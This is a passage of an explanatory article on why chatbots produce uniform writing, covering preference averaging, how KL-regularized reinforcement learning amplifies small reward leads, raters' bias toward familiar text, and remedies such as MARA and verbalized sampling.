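A direct test would tune one copy of a model on all the raters' choices and other copies on the choices of single readers or like-minded groups, then have each copy write many stories. If averaging causes the blandness, the separately tuned copies should differ from one another, and each should be more distinctive than the pooled copy. Each could still be repetitive, since a chatbot tuned to one reader who loves eerie stories might write the same eerie story every time. Nobody appears to have published this test for prose, though several experiments come close.

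Chakraborty and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each group of raters without knowing in advance which rater belonged to which group. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the models, and repeats. After four rounds, it had sorted every simulated rater correctly. They then trained a chatbot to maximize the reward of whichever group was currently worst served. On one dataset, GPT-4 compared this chatbot with the original model according to each group's taste. The new chatbot won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, while a chatbot trained on a single reward from a ten-to-one mix of the groups won 55.1% and 45.1%. Both groups did better with the chatbot trained on separate rewards, but win rates don't measure whether its writing became more varied.

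This remedy might even produce another uniform style. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) treats the solution as equivalent to training on the reward of the least-favoured group. That can't always be true, because with three equal groups of readers, a chatbot that served only the group that prefers eerie writing would leave the other two worse off than a mixture would. Where it is true, the chatbot still learns a single taste, only from a different group.

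Other researchers have kept raters' tastes separate in the reward model. *PAFO* first trains on everyone's choices, then continues training a copy on each minority group's data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward with several, and warns that methods based on fixed groups may fail because people's preferences shift. Such work shows how well a reward model can follow a person or group, not how a chatbot trained on it would write. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test for personalized reward models, reveals even less about house style. Its designers checked that style alone could not identify the right answer, because they wanted to test whether models follow each user's content requirements.

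Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, trained chatbots to match different preferences about values rather than prose. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers expressing different values, such as a religious or a secular response to a loss. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

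Zhang and colleagues then tried to steer models towards each set of values with four methods, including SFT and DPO. All four worked poorly when the training data came from ordinary sampling, even when the candidate answers came from 21 different models. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four candidates contained no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed a concern with security and survival, so raters could not choose one. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and all four methods learned every set of values better. If prose works the same way, separating the raters will achieve little unless the candidates include distinctive prose.

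Another option is to train a model to reproduce the whole spread of human answers. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tried this with a small Llama model and questions from the TV show *Family Feud*, each answered by 100 people. On questions the model had not seen, the distance between its answers and the human ones fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. But the tuned model lost some of its creative ability, so variety in short answers did not carry over to writing.

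Reinforcement learning can itself erase disagreement, even when a company is trying to preserve it. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that if the reward depends on the whole set of answers, as it does when the aim is to match the spread of human opinion, the answers compete with one another and training drifts towards the majority's answer. The paper supplies a correction to the standard algorithm.

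There is better evidence that models can write distinctively when they learn from one person's prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared expert human writers with models fine-tuned on the works of 30 individual authors. When GPT-4o was given only instructions and examples, readers with graduate training in creative writing had an estimated 32% chance of preferring its style to the human writer's. After fine-tuning, both these readers and general readers preferred the models' excerpts. The models learned by imitating an author, not from readers' choices, so the result doesn't test the effect of averaging raters' tastes, but it does make it unlikely that these models can write only bland prose.

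### Sameness without raters

The main objection to the averaging explanation is that models can become narrow before they learn from any preference data, as text-davinci-002 did after SFT alone. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared standard SFT with a variant that uses annotations on the training texts. Models trained the standard way wrote less diverse stories, and the gap remained when a different language model judged the diversity. Averaging raters' choices can't explain a difference between two forms of supervised training.

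Supporters of the averaging explanation can reply that raters influence the earlier stages too. Raters' scores helped select the answers that text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate, and the older chatbots that now supply many SFT examples may pass on a style they acquired from preference data. The same reply applies to Zhang and colleagues' finding that candidate answers are already alike when raters first see them, since finished chatbots wrote many of those candidates. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation much harder to test, because almost any narrowing could then be attributed to an earlier model's raters.

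A second difficulty is that chatbots also converge on answers that raters have no reason to disagree about. Few people would mark a chatbot down for naming an elm instead of an oak, so the pooled ratings of the two answers should be nearly equal. Yet the models in Parikh's one-word test nearly always chose oak. Averaging is a more plausible cause of the even-tempered tone of chatbots' advice and fiction, where a bolder choice would put some readers off.

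## Why reward maximization with a KL penalty narrows output

If raters prefer plain stories by only two to one, training can produce a chatbot that writes almost nothing else. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of narrowing, called mode collapse, to the training objective. Under common settings, a chatbot that optimized this objective perfectly, with good data and unlimited computing power, would produce very little variety. If so, mode collapse is not a failure of training, and a better algorithm for the same objective would only produce it more reliably.

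### The ratio of two answers

Dividing the formula for the optimal model, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), for one answer, a, by the same formula for another, b, cancels the normalizing constant and leaves

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

At the optimum, the ratio of answer a's probability to answer b's depends only on their ratio in the reference model and on a's reward lead divided by β, the weight on the KL penalty. Because the lead is in an exponent, each equal increase in it multiplies the ratio by the same factor. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the lead is 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

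Raters chose the plain frog story over each of the other three stories two times out of three, so its reward was ln 2 higher than theirs. If the reference model writes all four styles equally often, the optimal model writes the plain story 2^(1/β) times as often as any one of the others.

| β | Plain stories for each comic one | Share of plain stories | Share of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
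| 0.5 | 4 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

In every row, a third of the raters would pick the comic story over the plain one, but at β = 0.1 the chatbot writes a comic story about once in a thousand attempts. Averaging the raters' choices gave the plain story a higher reward, and maximizing that reward made the chatbot write the plain story almost every time.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. Two companies could therefore use the same β and get very different amounts of variety.

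### Answers with equal rewards

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the reference model's ratio stays the same, however small β is. This is very common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every incorrect one 0.

Suppose the reference model writes about a patient frog 60% of the time and about a frog who outwits a heron 3% of the time, and the other 37% of its answers aren't frog stories. Both plots earn a reward of 1, and the other answers earn 0. With a very small β, the optimal model drops the zero-reward answers and writes the patient frog story about 95% of the time and the heron story about 5%. The ratio between the two plots is still twenty to one, but the output is much more repetitive.

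Now suppose the heron story earns 0.3 more than the patient frog. The two plots are equally likely when

β = 0.3 / ln 20 ≈ 0.1

At β = 0.2, the patient frog story is still about 4.5 times as common as the heron story. At β = 0.05, the heron story is about 20 times as common as the frog story. Lowering β therefore changes which plot dominates, and both are common only in a fairly narrow range between these values. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as a knob that chooses between likely answers with lower rewards and unlikely answers with higher rewards.

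### Would a different penalty help?

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. Textbooks often call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering", and some researchers have adopted the forward KL in the hope of keeping more variety.

The textbook labels, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL, apply when the model is too rigid to match its target. A single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will settle on one hump under reverse KL and stretch across both under forward KL. A more flexible model can form two humps, and then either divergence can lead it to cover both.

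Reinforcement learning adds a further complication, because changing the penalty changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with a forward penalty and the best reward within the reference model's reach, the optimal model is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the four styles of frog story, this formula gives the plain story 42% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.1. That is gentler than 99.7%, but it is still a large majority from a two-to-one preference. Answers with equal rewards again keep the reference model's proportions.

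### Rewarding good but unlikely answers

GX-Chen and colleagues derive a remedy from the ratio formula, which they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. From the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks an anchor, z, the one the reference model was most likely to write. Each good answer y then gets a new reward,

r_new(y) = r(z) + β · ln(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

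while answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. The second term is a bonus for being unlikely. A heron story that is 20 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of about 0.3 at β = 0.1, which exactly makes up for its rarity. In the optimal model, all good answers are then equally likely. MARA also ignores how far an answer is above the threshold, so the plain story would lose its lead if all four styles passed.

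In one test, the small model Qwen2.5-3B had to print either 1 or 2 at random, and both numbers earned a reward of 1. After ordinary training, the model printed only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs. With MARA, it printed both about equally often in many runs.

In a second test, closer to ordinary chatbot use, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model on real users' requests, then measured how varied its answers were on a separate set of creative prompts.

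| Model | Distinct answers | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| Ordinary algorithm (RLOO) | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 |

The first column of figures counts answers that differ in function. Its standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward version of MARA looks clearly better than the ordinary algorithm. The last column uses embeddings to measure variety of meaning, which ordinary training reduced and neither version of MARA restored.

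One likely reason is that MARA equalizes probability across individual answers rather than across ideas. If there are a thousand good ways to tell the patient-frog story and fifty to tell the heron story, giving every telling the same probability still produces the patient frog 95% of the time. Results from drug design fit this explanation. On one task, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but their chemical structures were no more varied.

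### Matching preferences instead of maximizing reward

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a similar diagnosis, starting from a different goal for the chatbot. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, they argue that if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, a model asked to choose should say apples 70% of the time. Standard RLHF might raise that to 90%. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model almost never gives the minority's choice. Without a KL penalty, a 51–49 split among raters is enough to cause this.

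Xiao and colleagues emphasize that a perfect reward model would not solve the problem, because the KL penalty also passes on the reference model's bias. At β = 1, the share of apple answers rises from 70% to 90% if the reference model already says apples about 79% of the time. An unbiased reference model produces the same rise if β is about 0.39.

One proposed method replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards spread-out output, −ln π(y). The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(y), which reproduces the Bradley–Terry preferences exactly. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a practical version of this method reduced the distance between the chatbot's output and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. That reduction doesn't show whether readers would find the prose more varied, because the distance only measures fidelity to the reward model.

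For the frog stories, exact matching would give the plain style 40%. The method removes the amplification but keeps the plain style's lead, which came from pooling the raters' choices.

### What happens on the way to the optimum

In the number-printing test, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the model already favoured, but some did not. The ratio formula cannot explain these exceptions, because when rewards are equal, the optimal model never makes the less likely answer relatively more common. The outcome must therefore also depend on the path that training takes.

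Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that route. They analyse a simplified model that chooses from a list of outcomes and improves its average reward by small, exact steps. If p_i is the probability of outcome i, and a_i is its reward minus the current average reward, then

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

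The probabilities on the right make popular outcomes grow faster. Suppose the model writes the patient frog story 60% of the time, writes the heron story 30% of the time and fails 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both stories are 0.1 above average. The patient frog's term is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the heron's is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the patient frog's lead grows even though both stories earn the same reward.

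Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable under this objective seems too strong for chatbots. As failures become rare, both plots' advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows. If every outcome earned the same reward, the drift would stop. A KL penalty also pulls the model back towards the reference proportions, although Sinha and colleagues note that it needs careful tuning. Their argument applies most directly to training without a penalty, which is how Olmo 3's developers ran its reinforcement learning.

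A correction called inverse probability scaling divides each outcome's reward by how often the model currently produces it. Training then has an equilibrium where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm ended up in one region, while the corrected version covered all four.

The correction is harder to apply to prose. Two frog stories are almost never identical, so somebody has to decide which stories count as the same outcome. Bradley–Terry rewards also have no natural zero, but sampling in proportion to reward depends on where zero is set. If the plain story has a reward of 0.69 and its three rivals have rewards of 0, proportional sampling produces only plain stories. Adding 5 to every reward reduces the plain story's share to about 28%, although the gaps between rewards are the same.

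A model may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts with the case where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. As the KL penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the optimal model gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. A real model may only be able to get close to perfect accuracy by repeating a few safe answers, and a small β pushes it to do that.

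Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no direct access to the first symbol when it generates the last. It can still produce correct sequences by repeating one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output consisted of 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.05, 000 alone made up 99.3%. The six other correct sequences, which should have made up about half of the output, had almost disappeared.

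The same limited model could have come much closer to the ideal proportions, but only by making more mistakes. Dymetman also gave a model enough memory to represent the ideal solution, and it still collapsed under gradient training when β was small. A chatbot is far more flexible than the three-symbol model, so the example demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is in practice.

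### Proofs that the penalty prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses the same closed-form optimum to prove what looks like the opposite conclusion, that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. The proof covers a setup in which one model is trained to write subtly faulty reasoning steps and another is trained to catch them.

The proof shows that every possible output keeps a probability above zero, because a positive reference probability multiplied by an exponential is always positive. At β = 0.1, the comic frog story has a probability of 0.1%. At β = 0.01, its probability is still above zero, but the plain story is about 10^30 times as likely. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of collapse. A nonzero probability doesn't help a user who asks for fifty stories unless it is large enough for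 the comic story to turn up.

Korbak and colleagues had earlier interpreted the penalized objective as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In this interpretation, a small β makes even a slight difference in reward count as overwhelming evidence.

### An experiment that varies the penalty

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how a one-sided reward changes a model as the KL penalty weakens. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. The questions covered six pairs of opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 towards each side of each pair. They kept 1,536 questions for testing.

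The main measure, called the default, is the share of test questions on which the model assigns the higher probability to the trained side's answer when the prompt asks for neither side. It starts at 50% because the average includes training in both directions. Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty's strength, so the table shows their values converted to the convention above.

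| β | Default on the trained side |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 92% |

The rise was interrupted by a dip to 86% at β = 0.002. Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the effect carried over to free-form answers. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the average position of those answers moved from 4.4 at β = 0.2 to 6.2 at β = 0.001. Under the strongest penalties, models mostly stayed on the side they had favoured before training, as the ratio formula predicts when the reward lead is too small to overcome the reference model's preference.

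Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. At β = 0.001, a 75–25 split produced a default of 93%, practically the same as with unanimous labels, and a 55–45 split produced 70%. The reward models trained on the 55–45 data favoured the majority's side on only about two-thirds of the test questions. A chatbot could therefore score about 70% by following its reward model nearly every time, so the lower figure need not mean that its output was more moderate.

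These results support the theory, with some limitations. Each setting had only one run per value and direction. The default records which of two answers is more likely, not by how much, so it can't confirm the exponential formula. In most of the RLHF set-ups, the models put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters, so the score often compares two fairly unlikely outputs.

After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini defaulted to one side almost every time at every tested penalty strength (β) from 0.05 to 2. The penalty may have made so little difference because the labels were unanimous. If one answer always wins, a larger reward gap always fits the Bradley–Terry formula better, and no finite β can offset a gap that grows without limit. SFT on one side's answers made Llama 3.1 default to that side 100% of the time without any reward, so one-sided narrowing does not require reinforcement learning.

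The supervised models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Llama 3.1 could follow instructions to take either side on 88% of questions before training, but only 0.9% afterwards. Dierking and colleagues then trained it to recognize which answer expressed which value, which raised the figure to 95%, while the default stayed at 90%. The further training recovered the missing perspective, but the model still rarely expressed it unprompted.

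One proposal for keeping both sides in ordinary use is to let developers specify how often each perspective should appear and penalize departures from that target. In a preliminary test with two settings, this method moved the model closer to its target on one pair of values while reward training shifted it on another.

### Which answer wins

Amplification helps explain why models almost always chose oak in Parikh's one-word test. Suppose a model initially chooses oak 31% of the time, as the American students did, and all other trees earn equal rewards. At β = 0.01, a reward lead of 0.04 is enough to raise oak to the 95% seen in the models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead corresponds to raters choosing oak over another tree only 51% of the time.

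The same arithmetic applies to house style. If a reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any story that ends with a moral, the odds of a moral rise about 22,000-fold at β = 0.01. The mix of plots stays the same if morals were equally common in every plot to begin with.

But the rewards and the reference model are inputs to the formula, which would amplify a lead for elm just as much. A lead of 0.04 could easily be noise in a reward model, and noise would favour oak at one company and elm or maple at another. If rival companies' chatbots all say oak, either their reward models must share the same slight preference or their reference models must already favour oak before reinforcement learning.

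## Whether raters simply prefer familiar text

Rival chatbots would converge on similar prose if every company's raters slightly favoured whatever sounds most familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse. Unlike averaging, this explanation doesn't require raters to disagree, since even raters with identical tastes could share the bias.

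The hypothesis draws on four ideas from psychology. The mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968, is that people come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come easily to mind. Processing fluency is how easily people take something in, and easy text tends to seem truer and better to them. Schema congruity theory predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. A rater might enjoy a story about a patient old frog for any of these reasons without realizing that familiarity played a part.

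### A test with equally correct answers

To look for the bias in real preference data, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure of familiarity. They used the probability that a base model gives to a text, because a base model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. They then split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is how useful the answer is, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias toward familiar text. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

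The main test used HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. They computed each answer's average log-likelihood per token under a base model, then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to see whether the difference in likelihood predicted which answer raters found more helpful. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 when the base model was Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 when it was GLM 4.5.

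An answer whose likelihood exceeded the other's by one standard deviation of such differences had a 59–60% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. When the researchers analysed all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness ratings, and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

In a simpler check, Zhang and colleagues drew 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often a base model gave the higher probability to the answer that raters preferred. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

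| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Agreement, across five base models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture of sources | 58.8–61.7% |

Chance could produce the lowest figure, 51.6%, with 2,500 pairs, but the overall pattern is clear. The effect is modest, though. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the probability a base model assigns to a text explains only a small part of what raters want.

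In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 favoured likely text about as often as HelpSteer's human raters did. This supports the explanation, because the bias could survive in companies that have replaced human raters with models. But it weakens the link to psychology, because the mere-exposure effect is a finding about people. GPT-4 may have picked up the bias from human raters during its training, or it and the human raters may both have been responding to something else that likely text tends to have.

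### Likely text may also be better text

Clarity is an obvious candidate. Suppose two answers to a tax question are both correct, but one is well organized and the other rambles and contains typos. The base model will find the second answer less likely, and raters will find it less helpful because it is worse. The HelpSteer test would count this as typicality bias, since the two answers have the same correctness rating. The correctness rating also leaves out completeness, tone and whether the answer addresses what the user wanted to know.

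Length could also bias the test. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more context, so a longer answer tends to have a higher average likelihood per token. If raters like longer answers for other reasons, α will include some of that preference. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence and verbosity, so a more careful analysis of the same data could adjust for both.

Part of the difficulty is distinguishing a preference for familiar text from a preference for clear text. In the processing fluency account, people like text that is easy to read, but good writers also try to make their text easy to read, and a reader who prefers a clear sentence to a tangled one is hardly biased. An experiment could separate familiarity from clarity by showing some raters a particular phrase many times beforehand. If those raters then chose answers containing it more often than other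 raters did, familiarity would be the cause, because the phrase would be equally clear to both groups.

If reward rises with likelihood, training will favour likely text whether raters prefer it out of bias or for a good reason, such as clarity. The raters' reason therefore matters less for explaining sameness than for choosing a remedy. Removing a pure bias would do no harm, but if predictable prose is often clearer, a company that trained against predictability would lose some clarity too.

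### From a mild preference to a lopsided output

The effect on the chatbot follows from the formula for the optimal model. Substituting the two-part reward into it gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp([r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)] / β)

The part of the exponential that contains α equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

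Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With it, γ is greater than 1, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two equally useful answers is raised to the power γ. At α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, so an answer that was twice as likely as an equally useful one becomes about 104 times as likely (2^6.7). At β = 1, it would become about 3 times as likely. The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, except that training builds it into the model.

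The bias also makes it harder for a better answer to win. In the earlier example, a heron story 20 times rarer than the patient frog story needed a reward lead of 0.3 to become equally common at β = 0.1. With typicality bias, it needs to be better by

(α + β) · ln 20 = 0.67 × 3.0 ≈ 2.0

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who ignored familiarity would have to prefer the heron story 88% of the time. Weakening the KL penalty reduces the required lead, but never below α · ln 20, or about 1.7, because the lead must also offset the raters' bias toward familiar text.

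These numbers are only illustrations. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, though nobody has shown that a coefficient fitted to full-length answers applies to answers like "oak". For a 200-token story, the fitted α must be divided by 200, which makes γ about 1.03 and turns a 2-to-1 ratio into 2.04 to 1.

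The bias can still matter for stories, because the probabilities of two complete stories usually differ by far more than a factor of two. It is safer to calculate the effect from the measured odds. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in likelihood corresponded to a reward lead of about 0.35. At β = 0.1, that lead makes the ratio of the favoured answer to the other about 33 times what it was in the reference model.

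The derivation also differs from ordinary practice because Zhang and colleagues use the base model both to measure familiarity and as the reference model, whereas the reference model in RLHF is usually the SFT model. With an SFT reference, the optimal model combines the SFT model's tendencies with a preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability.

Typicality bias fits the one-word answers well. Companies train their base models on overlapping web text, so a preference for likely answers would push rival chatbots in the same direction. It would also break ties between equally good answers, such as oak and elm, something averaging can't easily explain.

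### Lighthouse keepers and rare phrases

The theory fits longer chatbot writing less well. If training favours familiar text, chatbots' stories should be full of the most ordinary names and places. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between the models. The words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and the stories often featured lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. None of this is typical of human writing. The words are uncommon in published literature and in pre-training data, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used.

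A supporter of typicality bias could reply that the formula depends on how likely a text is as a response to a particular prompt. Lighthouses may be rare on the web as a whole but common in texts that follow the words "write a short story". Similarly, "serendipity", the models' favourite when Parikh asked them to pick a word, may be a common answer to that question even though it is an uncommon word. To check the reply, researchers would have to give the same story prompts to base models and count how often lighthouses appear.

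But the preference data suggests that "Elias" could have become common because it appeared in stories that raters liked for other reasons. Hamilton and Mimno add that lighthouse stories are a small minority of the stories in post-training data, and that many of the stories in that data involve copyrighted characters or adult content. So a small set of examples seems to have had a disproportionate effect, and raters' familiarity with the material doesn't explain why it was this set.

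*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares chatbots' language with paraphrases and reports that leading models overuse rare word sequences and several constructions known to take more effort to read, such as nouns used as verbs and relative clauses without "that", as in "the frog the heron chased". The effects were smaller for essays, and models differed notably. If raters mainly rewarded ease of reading, training should have made these features rarer. Perhaps raters reward familiar ideas but also like phrasing that sounds sophisticated. That would fit the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that post-training can make stories more alike in meaning while making their wording more varied. Typicality bias would then explain some of the repeated content but much less of the chatbots' style.

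### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers and the probability of each. When the researchers asked a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same one every time, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. When they asked for five coffee jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones.

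The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt. It therefore tells the same joke each time it is asked for one, but lists different jokes when asked for five. Asking it to state each joke's probability as well should make the list also reflect how common each joke was in the base model's training data, so that a user can pick jokes at random in those proportions.

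The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, and also tried asking for a plain list without probabilities. They scored diversity as 100 times one minus the average cosine similarity between answers, so higher scores mean more variety.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
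| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, while quality scores from a language-model judge fell by one to three points. Plain lists, which leave out the probabilities, produced 59% to 89% of the diversity gain. The probabilities appeared to matter more when human raters compared stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling.

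Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no advantage in asking for probabilities. Their measure adds up the quality of all the distinct answers in a set and compares the total with that of a perfect set of the same size. On 92 open-ended questions with 50 answers each, GPT-4o scored 11.0% when asked to list all the answers it could, and 8.7% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model scored 10.0% without probabilities and 9.2% with them. Most of the benefit in both studies seems to come from asking for a list, though Liu and colleagues tested only these two models and their measure counts quality as well as variety.

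Liu and colleagues found that answers in a list got worse further down and averaged only about a third of the length of answers requested one at a time.

The probabilities do seem to help with a narrower task. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name a US state and compared its answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence between the two was 0.54 for single requests, 0.44 for a plain list and 0.14 for verbalized sampling. The plain list did poorly because it named every state once, which gave Vermont the same weight as California.

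### What a remedy can reveal about the cause

The success of verbalized sampling is not good evidence for typicality bias, although the same researchers proposed both. Their proof that the method works assumes a model that has already collapsed onto its reference model's most likely answer, and the bias, α, doesn't appear in the proof. A chatbot that had become narrow through SFT or a weak KL penalty would probably also give five different jokes when asked for five, because repeating a joke within a list would be an obvious mistake.

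The results do show that training had not erased the alternatives. In Tülu 3 70B, the diversity of answers to ordinary requests fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 15, recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Typicality bias can explain at most part of the fall, because a good part of it took place during SFT, before the model had learned from any preference data.

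A direct test would be to train two chatbots from the same starting point, one with the ordinary reward and one with α · ln π_ref(y) subtracted from it. If typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse, the second should give much more varied answers to ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this experiment, so their case for a causal link depends on combining the HelpSteer estimate with the formula.

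### Prose trained to be less predictable

Another way to test the theory is to train a chatbot to write less predictably. If raters' preference for predictable text is purely a bias, this should be possible without making the chatbot's prose worse. In August 2026, a new lab that blamed training for the sameness of AI prose released a model built for writing. *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026), a review in Every, an online publication about AI, found the model's prose less predictable but not necessarily better.

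This fits the idea that predictable prose is often clearer, but it is only weak evidence against typicality bias, because a reviewer who shared the bias would also undervalue unfamiliar prose. Prose can also be unpredictable in many ways, most of them bad. One reviewer's opinion of one model isn't enough to separate these explanations, but it is a reminder that making prose less generic doesn't necessarily make it good.

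Kannike (2026) had a similar result in a smaller project, *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, which fine-tuned a small model on 161 answers to remove habits such as em dashes and lists of three. A weighted count of these habits fell from 121 per thousand words to 12.5, close to the human range, but Kannike describes the resulting voice as "plain to the point of flat". An earlier version scored better, at 9.9, and wrote opinion pieces that contained no opinion. It had also started joining sentences with ", which". The score counts particular habits and doesn't measure predictability, so this is evidence about house style more than about typicality bias.

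Overexposure may explain why raters reward prose that users later complain about. Every's reviewer found the first few pieces of AI writing competent, if a little boring. A rater who compares two answers to one prompt is usually in the same position as someone reading their first piece. The rater may reasonably prefer an answer with a familiar opening or a neat closing line, and the rating task doesn't record that raters have already preferred answers with the same line in many other comparisons.

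## Annotators' dialect and background: the word "delve"

The best-known chatbot word is "delve", which most people seldom write. This is surprising because averaging raters' tastes and rewarding familiar text should both push chatbots towards ordinary words. A theory that spread in 2024 traces the word to the people whose work helped train ChatGPT, particularly the English used in African countries such as Nigeria and Kenya.

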